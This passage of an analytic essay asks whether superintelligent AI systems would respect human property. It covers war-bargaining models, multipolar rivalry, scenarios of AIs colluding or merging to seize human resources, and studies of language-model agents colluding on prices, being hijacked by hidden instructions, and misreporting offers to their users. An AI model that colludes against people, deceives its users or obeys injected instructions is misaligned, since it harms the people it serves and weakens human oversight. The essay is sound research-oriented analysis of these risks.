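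Even a lasting peace could leave people with very little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. If instead the AIs had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, they could expect 94.05% from fighting and humans 4.95%. A settlement that both sides prefer to war would then leave humans with at most 5.95%. People who had owned half of everything could lose nearly nine-tenths of their property without a war.

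### Do AI systems have to want human labour?

Salib and Goldstein admit that their argument fails if people have nothing to sell. People could sell their land and computers to AI systems, but after that they would have only their labour. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep this labour valuable. An AI system that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. But if it was short of energy, which people do need, it would have an incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

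Even without an energy shortage, AI systems could gain far less from human work than from seizing what people own. Suppose that AI systems gain $1 billion a year from human work and that humans own property worth $1 trillion. At a discount rate of 5%, all future human work is worth $20 billion to them, so they would gain far more from seizing the property than they would lose by giving up the work.

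The evidence that trade prevents violence has the same gap, since it comes from groups that each had plenty to offer the other. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

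Assadi avoids this problem because he expects people to live entirely on their property. He argues that AI systems would leave humans alone because doing so protects the systems' own savings, even if no human ever worked again. But his argument requires many AI systems that distrust one another, while Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player. If a single system dominated and had no use for human work, neither argument would give it a reason to leave humans alone. Salib and Goldstein say their argument doesn't hold for AI systems strong enough to overpower humanity without risk.

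### Force, will and the historical cases

Kulveit (2026), in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, criticizes economists for usually assuming that property is secure instead of explaining why. Owning something often means that a state or company has a database record of it. That record protects the owner only while the state controls the use of force, can detect violations and is willing to act on them. If AI systems detected violations and enforced property rights, human property would depend on their willingness to protect it.

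Developers might be able to train AI systems to respect the property of people who produce little. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* thinks property could survive because AI systems will follow their makers' specifications, much as they do now. But a company that could reliably make AI systems respect property could presumably also make them refuse to kill people or let people starve. Arguments about incentives matter most if that training fails.

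The removal of the Cherokee from Georgia shows how much property rights depend on a government's willingness to enforce them. In Assadi's account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in return for ploughs and training. The Cherokee did adopt modern farming, along with a government similar to the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties instead of stopping the settlers. Assadi considers this a mistake even in terms of American self-interest, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States and the wars against them became more costly.

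The case fits his theory less well than he suggests. The Cherokee had signed treaties with the United States for decades, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The army still drove them out in 1838. The western tribes learned that they might be next, but were too weak to make the United States regret it. American settlers, whose confidence mattered far more to the economy, had no reason to fear for their farms, because the government decided by race whose property to protect. AI systems that denied property rights only to humans could likewise go on trusting one another.

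Assadi also told Filan that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just. It would have taken about nine-tenths of the land through partly forced sales. Fear of setting a bad precedent may therefore do more to prevent total robbery than to prevent partial robbery. Assadi can imagine humans ending up with less than they were owed, particularly if they deny AI systems all rights and then fight a war with them.

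Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which taking everything was rational for the conquerors. British colonists killed many of the Aboriginal people in the early nineteenth century and moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where the majority died. Assadi attributes this to the enormous gap in technology, the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with, and the absence of a shared property system. The claim about negotiation is doubtful, since the colonial agent George Augustus Robinson persuaded many of the survivors to leave. The gap between humans and a superintelligence would be far wider than the gap in Tasmania. Assadi hopes that humans and AI systems will have shared a legal system for years before that gap opens, but the Cherokee lost their land despite a long history of treaties.

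British India is a more encouraging example. The British did not confiscate everything, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. Assadi gives a similar example: the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture until an adviser suggested taxing them instead. But Indian peasants and Chinese farmers produced something worth taxing, and Indian princes helped the British govern cheaply. These cases show that conquerors often spare people who are useful to them, so they offer little reassurance for people who don't produce much.

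### Losing property without anyone breaking the law

Indian princes gave up their states after independence in return for annual payments, which the new constitution guaranteed. In 1971 the Indian parliament amended the constitution and abolished the payments. This was lawful, and the princes could not stop it because they were a small minority in a democracy.

Humans could become a minority much faster. If a country gave the vote to one million AI systems and their number doubled every month, there would be 256 million of them after eight months, more than the number of Americans who can vote. They could then pass a 100% tax on human wealth. Hanson acknowledges a similar worry that immigrants might vote to overturn the laws under which the existing population prospers.

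Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems copy themselves without oversight, and they are undecided about giving them the vote. They observe that foreign companies and immigrants can have secure property without voting, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trading with them. This incentive protects AI systems from human voters for as long as AI systems are productive, but it would do much less to protect unproductive humans if AI systems made the laws.

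People could also keep every legal right and still be unable to afford what they need. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson lists being outbid by the rich among the reasonable fears about robots, and gives sea views as an example. Land and energy matter more than sea views, because food depends on both. Suppose a woman receives $50,000 a year from bonds and spends $5,000 of it on food. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until food costs 20 times as much, her food would cost $100,000, twice her income, even though nobody had taken her property. If her income had come from farmland whose rent also rose 20-fold, she would have $1 million a year and could easily afford to eat.

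Hanson replies that interest rates have long been high enough for modest savings to support many descendants, provided that property stays secure. This works if savings grow faster than the price of necessities. At a return of 20% a year, savings grow about sixfold in ten years, while food whose price rises 10% a year becomes only 2.6 times as expensive. But this doesn't help people who start with no savings.

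Between 1604 and 1914, the British Parliament passed more than 5,000 acts enclosing common land and open fields in England. Landowners with a legal title received a share of the land. Many villagers who had grazed a cow there only by custom received little or nothing. A person whose only income was a government payment would be closer to the villagers' position than to the landowners', because the next parliament could cut the payment.

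## Would rival superintelligences hold one another in check?

In arguing that AI systems would respect human property, Guive Assadi assumes that there are many of them and that each has reason to fear the others. This is a multipolar world, in which several AI systems have similar power, as opposed to a unipolar world, in which one system or its owner dominates. Rivalry among powerful people has often protected everyone else, as when a tenant hires a lawyer to take on the landlord's lawyer. Some writers hope that rivalry among superintelligences would protect humans too, even once they are too slow and weak to protect themselves.

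### Brin's reciprocal accountability

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the physicist and science fiction writer David Brin proposes rewarding AI systems for exposing one another's misconduct. He argues that only competition with other powerful people has ever restrained the powerful. Lawyers, for example, catch other lawyers' tricks because they have the same skills and a reason to look. Similarly, he thinks a superintelligence could keep up with another one, though no human regulator could.

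The plan needs separate competitors that others can identify. Brin wants distinct AI individuals of roughly equal strength, and he rejects three common pictures of future AI: tools of a few companies and governments, software that copies itself without limit, and a single all-powerful machine. Each individual would have a registered name and a "soul kernel", a core record stored on one piece of hardware. A system could do most of its work elsewhere, but customers and rivals could check its kernel and refuse to deal with any system that failed. Weaker systems would need a stronger one to vouch for them. Informers would earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

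Brin's blog post *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023) suggests letting systems that grow large and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, which would keep the competitors similar in size. He admits that some systems would cheat anyway. The basic idea is older, and a Foresight Institute page credits Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* with an influential early version. Brin (2026) still considers reciprocal competition the only method that has ever tamed human predators.

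Brin's rewards would strengthen a deterrent that Katja Grace described, the risk that a fellow plotter informs. If 20 AI systems plotted to seize human property and each independently had a 10% chance of reporting the plot, it would have only a 12% chance of staying secret. People could also afford the reward. If they owned $1 trillion and the plot had an even chance of success, an equal share would be worth an expected $25 billion to each plotter. A reward slightly above that, about 2.5% of what people stood to lose, would make informing more profitable. But a warning helps only if somebody can stop the other 19 systems. Human police could not, so Brin's plan also needs AI systems that would fight on people's behalf.

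### When could rivals stay level?

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute argues in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that researchers have paid too little attention to worlds with many AI systems. In such worlds, more groups could build biological weapons or attempt a takeover. But a single controlling organisation could impose one set of values permanently, attract ruthless people to its top jobs and give attackers a single target. Rival countries that expected such an organisation to emerge might strike first. Duettmann doesn't claim that a multipolar world is more likely or definitely safer. She would encourage one by funding specialised AI tools instead of one general agent, and by building software from isolated parts that each have only the access they need, so that breaking into one part doesn't expose the rest.

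Beren Millidge, who expects people's share of wealth to shrink, sees another advantage in having many AI systems. If the first superintelligence will control everything, its makers have to get its goals right at the first attempt. With many systems, they can learn from early failures, and well-behaved systems can contain a bad one as police contain criminals. In a 2026 essay, he leans weakly towards expecting a multipolar world. That would require similarly capable rivals, self-improvement slow enough to keep them so, and defences at least as strong as attacks. For people to benefit, some of the AI systems would also have to be on their side.

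The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of the race. The first AI system to become powerful prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rivals, while the next one prepares a defence. The leader ends up alone if

$$T_{\text{attack}} < T_{\text{lag}} + T_{\text{defence}},$$

where $T_{\text{lag}}$ is how far behind the second system is. If it is about 60 days behind, an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, the leader almost certainly wins. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3, the leader wins only about 0.3% of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer a multipolar world, but they tentatively think that attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, which would favour the leader.

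Cyberattacks illustrate the problem, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 99% of them, the attacker still has about a 63% chance of finding one the defender missed. If each side finds 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%. More effort on both sides can therefore favour defence, but only once the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

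The faster AI systems improve themselves, the larger the lead a head start gives. If AI ability doubles every week, a system three months ahead is about 8,000 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every six months, the same head start makes it only 1.4 times as capable. Millidge expects a pace closer to the slower one. Training a new model now takes three to six months, new chips and power supplies take longer, and each improvement seems to need more effort than the last.

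A small lead might not last, because others can unite against the leader. Millidge compares this to strategy games in which players gang up on whoever is ahead. Two systems of equal strength could together defeat one 1.4 times as strong as either, but no plausible coalition could defeat one 8,000 times as strong. He also points out that better security, which protects people from hostile AI systems, would also protect those systems from a friendly one trying to disable them.

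### What is one ally in 20 worth?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask readers to imagine that each new AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system takes over, people have a 10% chance that it is on their side. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them should be. With 20 systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

This improvement is smaller than it looks, because a single aligned AI system among 20 has much less power than one that rules the world. The expected share of power on the human side is 10% whether there is one system or 20. With 20, people are likely to have a little of the power on their side, instead of a small chance of having all of it. The chance that most of the 20 systems are aligned is less than one in a million.

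How much a minority ally can do depends on what the other systems want. Suppose a plan to take human property needs the support of 11 of the 20, and people have one reliable ally. If each of the other 19 independently has a 50% chance of supporting the plan, the ally casts the deciding vote about 18% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, this falls to 0.5%. An ally that could defend its own territory would help more. A twentieth of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's would be 50 times today's output, more than enough to support everyone.

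The 88% also depends on each system's alignment being independent of the others', which is doubtful. AI companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. A flaw in those methods could affect every model, and a thousand copies of one model would all have the same goals. The table shows how much the 88% changes if the 20 systems belong to fewer families, each with members that are either all aligned or all misaligned.

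| Independent families among the 20 systems | Chance that at least one system is aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Shared methods could help, since a method that worked would make every system friendly. But they also make adding more systems a poor substitute for learning how to align them.

### Why AI systems might side with one another

Even AI systems with different goals might cooperate against people. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued since 2008 that AI systems could cooperate much more easily than people can. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares them to companies, which can trade or merge. Trading involves haggling and enforcing contracts, while merging makes it harder for the owners to control those who act for them. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems.

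To see how merging would work, suppose one system wants to build telescopes and another wants to prove theorems. If they fought, the telescope-builder would have a 60% chance of winning, and the war would destroy 20% of their combined resources. On average, the telescope-builder would end up with 48% of the original resources and its rival with 32%. Instead, they could design a third system that spends 60% of the resources on telescopes and 40% on theorems, check that it has these goals, and hand everything over to it. Both would do better than by fighting, and they would no longer need a court to settle their disputes.

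Dai concludes in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and Robin Hanson had hoped those laws would also keep people safe. Dai also concludes that a system people could shut down or retrain might be unable to merge with one they could not, which would put the systems most obedient to people at a disadvantage.

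Thane Ruthenis also argues, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, that superintelligences could cooperate against people without exchanging a message. Two suspects who know each other well may invent the same alibi in separate rooms, because each can guess what the other will say. Ruthenis expects superintelligences to reason more and more alike as they improve, since for any goal and situation some decision is best. Each could then work out that if it joined a plot, the others would too. People couldn't take part because they couldn't predict what the machines would do.

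Shared skill at reasoning would not be enough to make superintelligences collude against people. Two chess masters understand each other's thinking very well and still try to win. Systems that reasoned alike might all conclude that robbing people would set a dangerous precedent. A friendly system could also predict a plot as well as the plotters could, then warn its human allies.

Ruthenis thinks the powerful can unite against the weak without any such unusual reasoning, because they communicate better with one another. In his story, two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe tries to play them off against each other. But a point that takes him ten minutes to explain takes their diplomats two seconds to exchange, so they can make 300 offers to each other for every one he makes. The two nations reach a deal that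 suits them both, and he has no say in it.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo finds the same pattern in colonial history. European powers fought one another constantly, yet managed to divide much of the world between them. In 1900, eight countries sent a joint force to China to put down the Boxer Rebellion, and by 1917 all eight were fighting in the First World War, on opposite sides. Kokotajlo imagines a Native American who expects to be safe because Europeans have laws and a balance of power among themselves, an expectation that would have been disastrously wrong.

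### Coalitions of people and machines

One commenter on Ruthenis's essay replies that colonial powers mostly raced against one another and that Indigenous nations joined different sides. The commenter argues that the choice of ally mattered, and that the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. But the Cherokee later lost most of their land, as Assadi's account of their removal shows. Siam, now Thailand, is a better example of a weak country that benefited from rivalry. It stayed independent between the British and French empires but had to give up much of its territory.

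The commenter also expects partly aligned AI systems to form a coalition, because they would share a concern for people. Systems without that concern would then have to form their own coalition, despite sharing no goal. The commenter compares this to the Second World War, in which the democracies had common values and the Axis powers had little in common except their enemies. But the Soviet Union fought alongside the democracies, so allies without common values can stay together out of need for long enough to win.

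People would also have to bring something useful to a coalition. Early on, they would have plenty to offer because they own the data centres, run the governments and can decide which systems to switch on. A comment on Duettmann's essay points out that people too weak to defeat either of two warring superintelligences might still decide which one won. This requires the two to be almost equal. If one side has 50.1% of all military power and the other has 49.8%, people with the remaining 0.1% can't change the outcome. They would need more than the 0.3-point gap between the two sides, and their share would shrink as the AI systems grew.

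### Why even clever bargainers might fail

Merging and secret plots both require AI systems to reach agreements and keep them. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard theory of war to conflict between people and AI, and much of it also applies to conflict between AI systems. As in Salib and Goldstein's example of a costly war, some settlement suits both sides as long as they agree about their chances. Let $p_A$ be side A's estimate of its own chance of winning, $p_B$ side B's estimate of its own, and $d$ the fraction of resources that a war would destroy. A deal that satisfies both sides exists only if

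$$(1-d)(p_A + p_B) \le 1.$$

Superintelligence A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war against superintelligence B, and B thinks its own chance is 60%. If war would destroy 20% of the resources they are dividing, A demands at least 56% of the resources and B demands at least 48%. Those demands add up to 104%, so no deal is possible. Agreement is harder when war is less destructive. If war would destroy only 1%, a deal is possible only if their estimated chances of winning add up to about 101% or less.

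AI systems could easily disagree about their chances of winning a war. Goldstein notes that scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, that no AI system has ever fought a war, and that both sides have reason to bluff. Superintelligences might be better than people at judging a rival's strength, but they would also be better at hiding their own.

A deal may also not last if one side is growing stronger. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are equally strong today, but B will have a 90% chance of winning a war from next year onwards. A war would destroy 20% of the resources. If A fights now, it has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, so it can expect 40% of the resources in each of the next ten years, a total of 4 years' worth. If it waits, B can demand at least 72% from next year, which leaves A with at most 28%. Even if B handed over everything this year, A would get at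 most $1 + 9 \times 0.28 = 3.52$ years' worth. So A attacks, although both would be better off if B could make a binding promise to share.

A merged successor would solve this problem if both sides could check its goals. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* doubts that they could. Modern AI systems may have no explicit list of goals to combine, and an AI might learn as little about another system's intentions from reading its code as people learn about a stranger's from a brain scan. This is a good reason to doubt that today's systems could merge, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligences, which might learn to inspect one another or build a successor with clearer goals than their own.

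People wouldn't necessarily be better off if AI systems failed to agree with one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people could become civilian casualties of a long war between AI systems. Human armies sometimes limit wars by treating cities or borders as focal points, as Assadi says people do with secure property. Goldstein worries that AI systems without cities or civilians would share fewer of these limits with people. Two warring AI systems might agree to spare each other's data centres but have no such rule about cities. People would be safest if AI systems trusted one another enough to keep the peace but not enough to conspire, and nobody knows how to produce that level of trust.

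### Do AI systems collude on prices?

Price experiments test a mild form of cooperation against outsiders. Sellers can collude to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, if each learns that cutting its price will provoke the others to cut theirs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the study by Fish and colleagues that first tested this with language models. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of cooperation. They soon charged more than competitive prices, and their written plans showed concern about price wars.

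Using different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market with four sellers, each run by a cheap model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. The sellers could see past prices but couldn't communicate. Each unit cost 1.00 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05. Each seller had an incentive to undercut the others, since cutting its price to 1.50 while they stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit for that round by about 70%.

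Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. With Google's Gemini they captured 72%, and with DeepSeek 24%. Sellers using OpenAI's model captured none, because their prices drifted too high and drove customers away. On average, mixed markets were no less collusive than single-model markets. Of the mixed markets, only the one with all four models was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Gemini tended to raise prices, and in mixed markets Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less than Gemini did.

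Other differences between sellers matter more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers, how far ahead the sellers planned and what they could see. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares mainly about immediate profit | 10% |
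| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The fall in collusion between three and five sellers supports the hope that large groups of AI systems would find it hard to conspire. But a difference in ability between models barely reduced collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Companies may also strengthen collusion without meaning to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents colluded more steadily after researchers tuned the agents' instructions for profit, and that the behaviour carried over to new markets.

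Something similar has happened outside the laboratory with simpler software. A 2024 study of German petrol stations, which Lee cites, found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one did.

These sellers colluded because they had been told to make money, as human sellers do, and not out of loyalty to other machines. The experiments still count against the idea that separate owners and different designs are enough to make AI systems police one another. A plot to take over would be much harder to arrange than a high price, since the systems couldn't practise it over hundreds of rounds. But Lee's models were the cheapest available and did little or no reasoning before each decision, so a superintelligence would presumably be far better at finding ways to collude.

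### Do AI systems favour other AIs?

AI systems would be more likely to side with one another if they preferred machines to people. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Five models each served as writer and judge. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

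The models don't seem to have been favouring their own work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices and found that a model chose its own text only about 2 percentage points more often than its general preferences would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points. So the models share a taste for a certain style of writing rather than a loyalty to machines, and a person can get the same advantage by having an AI system write the description. But the shared taste supports the warning from Catalini and colleagues that AI systems checking other AI systems may miss the same errors.

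The trust that models express can also differ from the choices they make. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms at various tasks. All eight gave the experts higher average ratings. The models then saw ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and had to bet on one of the two. The expert was right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%, or the other way round, so a model that always chose the more accurate one would have bet on each equally often. For predictions of students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time. These results come from 2024 models, and smaller models were more prone to the error. The models may also have learned from their training text that algorithms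 often predict better than experts. That would mean they misjudged the evidence in front of them, not that they were siding with algorithms.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models predicted salaries about 10% higher when a job title was changed to an AI-related one and every other detail stayed the same. This preference for AI as a subject could steer students and investors towards AI, but we can infer little from it about whether AI systems would help one another against people.

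The most direct test of group loyalty is somewhat reassuring. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and had them share out points, where giving one recipient more meant giving the other less. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of AI agents, but not when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of treating people fairly that the models learned in training. They also warn that the norm applies only while an agent believes it is dealing with people. In a world where machines do nearly all the buying and selling, an agent would usually have good reason to assume that it was dealing with another machine.

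## Could people hold their own through AI agents that act for them?

A friendly superintelligence might protect people from its rivals, but people would have to hope that one existed. A more direct plan is to give every person an AI agent that bargains, invests and votes for them. People already rely on representatives who know more than they do. For example, a tenant who knows no law can get a fair settlement from her landlord if she has a good lawyer. If everyone had such an agent, AI systems would still compete with one another, but on people's behalf.

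### Krier's case for bargaining through agents

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the fullest case for this plan in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours could settle a dispute about smoke without a regulator, because whichever side valued the air more would pay the other.

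In practice, bargaining costs too much. Suppose a factory could earn an extra $200,000 by producing smoke that does $30 of harm to each of 10,000 residents. The total harm of $300,000 exceeds the factory's gain, so the residents should be able to stop the factory or make it pay. But if joining the negotiations takes $50 worth of each resident's time, none will bother. If AI agents can negotiate for a few cents per resident, the residents can jointly demand $300,000, and the factory will give up the plan or fit filters.

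Krier imagines millions of such deals. A delivery truck might pay a small fee to enter a street where a child has asthma, while a woman in labour drives through free. Under his proposal, the state would still enforce contracts, decide who starts with which rights, and ban acts too dangerous to allow at any price, such as releasing a pathogen. Agents would cast equal votes, rather than bid, on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood.

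A single resident could still hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes bargaining clubs, in which each household privately states the least it would accept and software turns the answers into one offer. He argues that households gain nothing by padding their figures because they all receive the same price, but this is wrong for the household with the highest figure, since the price must be at least that high for everyone to accept. Suppose the highest true minimum among 100 households is $1,000 and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total. The household with that minimum could claim $1,400, and everyone would receive $1,400. If it claimed $1,600, the deal would collapse. Krier would discourage such bluffs by taxing people on the values they claim, which might work, but somebody would have to impose the tax.

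In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues are more cautious. They expect a huge economy of agents to emerge whether or not anybody plans it, with negotiations too fast for people to follow. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They suggest keeping agent markets partly separate from the human economy, perhaps with their own currency, so that a crash in one doesn't spread to the other.

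They also suggest giving every user the same amount of this currency. Agents would then bid for shared resources, such as computing time, until no user would prefer another user's purchases to their own. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin devised this test of fairness. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding. People without agents would also be left out.

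Both proposals therefore need agents that are loyal to their users and roughly as strong as the agents they bargain with. People also need some way to tell when an agent is disloyal or too weak, even though they understand less than it does.

### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Each employee had a $100 budget and told the AI model Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained in the office chat system without consulting anybody. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

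Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market to collect data. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. It sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly 12% to 13% on each trade. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

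The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people with Haiku rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred Haiku's results, although they could compare the two. This undermines Krier's main safeguard, because he expects users to abandon bad agents quickly once switching is easy, and they can do that only if they can recognise a bad agent.

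The experiment was small, and colleagues trading ping-pong balls have little reason to cheat one another. Nobody haggled in person for comparison, so the results don't show whether having a weak agent is better or worse than having none.

Weak agents can reduce the total gain from a deal as well as their own users' share of it. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured efficiency of 98.9% for the strongest class of models, 96.4% for the middle class and 91.0% for the weakest. Most of the overall loss came from deals that both sides had reason to accept but whose terms could have been better.

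### A simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents in a larger market with invented customers. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish and outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing.

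When the search tool returned the three best matches, some customer agents came close to the best possible result. They did worse with a more realistic search tool, and increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In a real market, this would give businesses more reason to invest in speed than in better food.

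Bansal and colleagues also planted fake awards and hidden instructions in some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost impossible to fool, but GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier. Hidden instructions often made them send all their payments to the cheating business. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents probably choose better. The gap between strong and weak agents may be harder to close, because sellers can use better AI to invent better tricks.

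### What happens to people with weaker agents?

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can differ in whether they have agents, how good their agents are and how many they can run. A company with a thousand agents can explore many negotiating strategies at once, though the benefit shrinks if the agents all think alike.

Krier replies that AI becomes cheap quickly, and that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But unlike a phone, an agent in a lawsuit or a wage negotiation does less for its user when the other side gets a better one. His comparison works better for tasks without an opponent. An agent that fills in benefit forms or explains a medical bill only has to be good enough, and such help would matter most to people who can't afford an accountant or a lawyer. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds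 that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms now have over their users.

Krier proposes that governments provide basic agents, as they provide public defenders, or give everyone vouchers for computing time. A basic agent may still lose to an expensive one, though. Another remedy is to certify agents' abilities so that people can insist on an evenly matched opponent. But a large landlord, for example, would have little reason to agree to an even match unless the law required it.

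People with a common interest could also pool their money. If 10,000 tenants of the same landlord each paid $5 a month, they could spend $50,000 a month on one very strong agent to negotiate their rent. Pooling would not help a tenant in a dispute with her neighbour, or people with no money to pool.

### Can people tell whether an agent is loyal?

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, hopes that agents will be people's "faithful representatives". But companies will design most agents and make money from them, as *The Coasean Singularity* notes, and a company's interests may differ from its users'. Suppose an AI travel agent is free because hotels pay commission to the company that runs it. If the agent books a $210 room when an equally good one costs $200, the user would have to repeat the search to discover the cheaper room.

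An agent can also mislead its user without any commercial motive. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent received only a description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult the user, who had to approve the final deal but couldn't see what the agents said to each other. Payouts were 13.7% higher on average with a user present. An opening conversation alone produced about half of that gain, and a user who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" produced none.

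When a user was present, agents also misled or pressured that user in 14.3% of games. One agent reported a $48 offer as $52. False or misleading statements and similar misconduct toward the other side roughly doubled. This behaviour did not correlate with the payout, so a user couldn't infer from a good deal that the agent had been honest.

GPT-5.6 Terra played the users, so the higher payouts show that consulting somebody helps an agent, but the experiment didn't test whether consulting a human would. A second agent could read the transcripts and look for lies, but the user would have to trust that agent too, and two agents built on the same model might make the same mistakes.

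Shared mistakes could matter most in voting. Krier suggests that agents could learn people's values and take part in political decisions continuously instead of every few years. Suppose 52% of voters support a proposal and 5% of all agents vote the wrong way at random. The proposal still passes with 51.8%, because most of the errors cancel out. But suppose the agents share a slight bias, so that 5% of supporters' agents vote the wrong way and no opponents' agents do. Support then falls to 49.4% and the proposal fails, even though only about half as many agents made a mistake. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about markets, where even slight differences between human and AI behaviour can have much larger effects once everyone has reacted to them.

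### One agent each, or one agent for everyone?

Loyal agents may also do badly as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve all the users, in 77 scenarios where people shared something scarce. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another.

| Shared task | Measure of success | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
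|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers share machines for testing code before a deadline | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Urgent patients need appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

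In a fourth setting, users ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request. The shared agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the separate agents did. With separate agents, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for that agent to read it before ordering.

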